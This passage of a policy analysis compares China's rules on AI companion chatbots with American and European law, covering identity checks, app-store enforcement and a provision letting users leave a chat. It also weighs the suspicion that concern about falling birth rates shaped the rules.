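China's rules also depend on a system for checking app users' identities that other governments mostly lack. Chinese users register for apps with an identity number or a phone number tied to their identity, and game companies already use this system to tell children from adults. Many European countries issue identity cards, but they don't have the practice of asking for one whenever somebody installs an app. Just Security describes a national identity system as absent in the United States and Europe, which is too simple for Europe.

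Building such a system for chatbots would create new risks. CCIA points out that collections of identity documents attract thieves and that age checks have led to some serious data breaches. It also cites France's data protection authority, which reviewed the available methods in 2022 and found none that was reliable, covered the whole population and respected privacy. Methods have improved since, and New York tries to address the problem by requiring at least one option that is anonymous or needs no documents. But China's system is also weak evidence that identity checks work, since children can get past it with a relative's number.

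American officials could adopt something like China's app-store checks, which let regulators reach thousands of small developers through a few companies. The United States has no companion filing for stores to check, but officials there are starting to use app stores for age checks, as in California's 2026 law. A later law could also require stores to check for a published crisis protocol.

The obstacles differ widely between Chinese provisions. The middle column below is a judgement about the United States, where the free-speech problem is greatest.

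| Chinese provision | Main obstacle in the US | Nearest American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Small | Notices in the state companion laws |
| Stop promptly when a user asks to leave | Probably small | Limits on simulated guilt, mostly for minors |
| No excessive catering or induced dependence | Vague wording, and it restricts what the companion may say | Lists of banned techniques for minors |
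| Contact a relative or friend in a crisis | Privacy, and the operator must hold the contact's details | California: notice to a linked parent |
| No virtual partners for minors | Age checks and teenagers' speech rights | Bans or preventive duties in New York and Georgia |
| Send a safety assessment to officials | No agency has this task | California: the operator keeps its own assessment |

The provision on leaving requires no identity card, new agency or definition of dependence, and no American companion law gives adults an equivalent. The ban on inducing dependence is the most original part of the Measures and probably the hardest to adopt in another legal system.

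A European government would face fewer free-speech obstacles than an American one, because European courts allow more regulation of harmful speech. It could also build on the AI Act's existing ban on manipulation, so it has less need for a Chinese model.

According to the commentary that reports Daum's finding, the Measures could influence American law indirectly. American technology companies often argue that regulation at home would let China win the AI race. That argument is weaker when China regulates companions more heavily than the United States does, so the Measures could help American legislators pass laws, even if those laws look nothing like the Measures.

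### Marriage, births and the rule's reputation

Many people in China suspect that the government also wants to stop chatbots from reducing marriages and births. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) quotes Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu who uses AI but says she isn't very attached to it, as saying that any app "getting women too engaged to give birth in real life gets banned". Carnegie co-author Matt Sheehan told the Wall Street Journal, in comments repeated by Fox Business, that officials dislike the idea of many people having deep relationships with chatbots that could take them "out of the marriage market". He asked readers to imagine 15 million Chinese women saying, three or four years from now, that they won't have children because their partner is a chatbot. The Guardian also listed singledom among the problems that Beijing fears AI might make worse.

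The reasons a CAC official gave in April do not mention births. Neither does Quartz's list of regulators' concerns, which adds radicalisation and compulsive use. Sixth Tone reports a Chinese news magazine's related worry that people who become attached to an AI companion may lose the ability to settle conflicts and form deep relationships. That worry could extend to marriage, but it applies just as well to friends and colleagues.

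Circumstantial evidence supports the suspicion that concern about marriage and births helped shape the Measures. *Silencing the baby question* (2026), published by the little-known outlet Hamrakura, reports that China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, or 5.63 for every 1,000 people, the lowest rate since 1949. The outlet also describes Lunar New Year censorship campaigns in 2025 and 2026 that singled out online speech about family. If officials already treat what people read about marriage as a demographic problem, they have probably thought about AI boyfriends too. The Measures also forbid damage to users' real relationships and bar providers from aiming to replace social interaction, which would suit a government that wants people to form couples.

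But the rules are poorly suited to raising the birth rate. They leave virtual partners legal for adults and ban them outright only for under-18s, who are too young to marry. Chinese law sets the minimum age at 20 for women and 22 for men. An official could reply that habits form early. Even so, a government that mainly wanted more babies would surely have restricted virtual partners for women in their twenties first, and the CAC could have added that restriction between the draft and the final version.

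Beijing also has demographic reasons to favour AI companions. The Guardian reports that the government is turning to AI to offset future labour shortages, and the Measures encourage its use to keep older people company. Liang Ge, a lecturer in digital sociology at the University of Manchester, told the newspaper that the government has already recognised such applications as a vital part of everyday life.

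The experts Fu interviewed give a simpler explanation. Yolanda Ma, who works on AI governance at ERA, a British non-profit, sees the Measures as part of a tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems, and cites the suicides of young Americans as an example. The law professor Angela Zhang also thinks the psychological risks seen in the United States gave Beijing a strong incentive. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote in April about harm to mental health and real-life relationships. In a February article, Sheehan and Singer attributed the draft to concerns about addiction and suicide and did not mention marriage or births. Sheehan may have learned more by July, or may have been answering a reporter's question about a possible future.

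Concern about births was probably part of the background to the rules, but no public document or official statement quoted in these accounts connects it to a particular provision, and the official reasons explain the text better. It is also doubtful that taking away companions would lead people to have more children. Song, for example, does not want children, and she did not lose a boyfriend in July.

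The suspicion matters abroad, whether or not it is right, because foreign readers often learn of the rule and its suspected motive together. SAYS, a Malaysian news site, states as fact that the policies exist to reverse a plummeting birth rate. In Saudi Arabia, Ajel News' *AI relationships spark marriage concerns in China as new laws emerge* (2026) presents the restrictions as a response to fears that young people will choose AI partners over marriage.

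This could make the rules more attractive to governments that worry about their birth rates or want to promote traditional families, since they might like a law that defends "real relationships". In the United States and much of Europe it would make the rules less attractive, because limiting adults' use of AI companions would look like an attempt to push women into marriage. Article 8's wording is open to this objection because it implies that the state can tell which relationships are real enough to protect.

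A legislator there who wants to adopt the useful part of China's rule would do better to argue from consent. An app should let a 30-year-old leave at midnight because she has asked to, whether or not she is married or wants to be.
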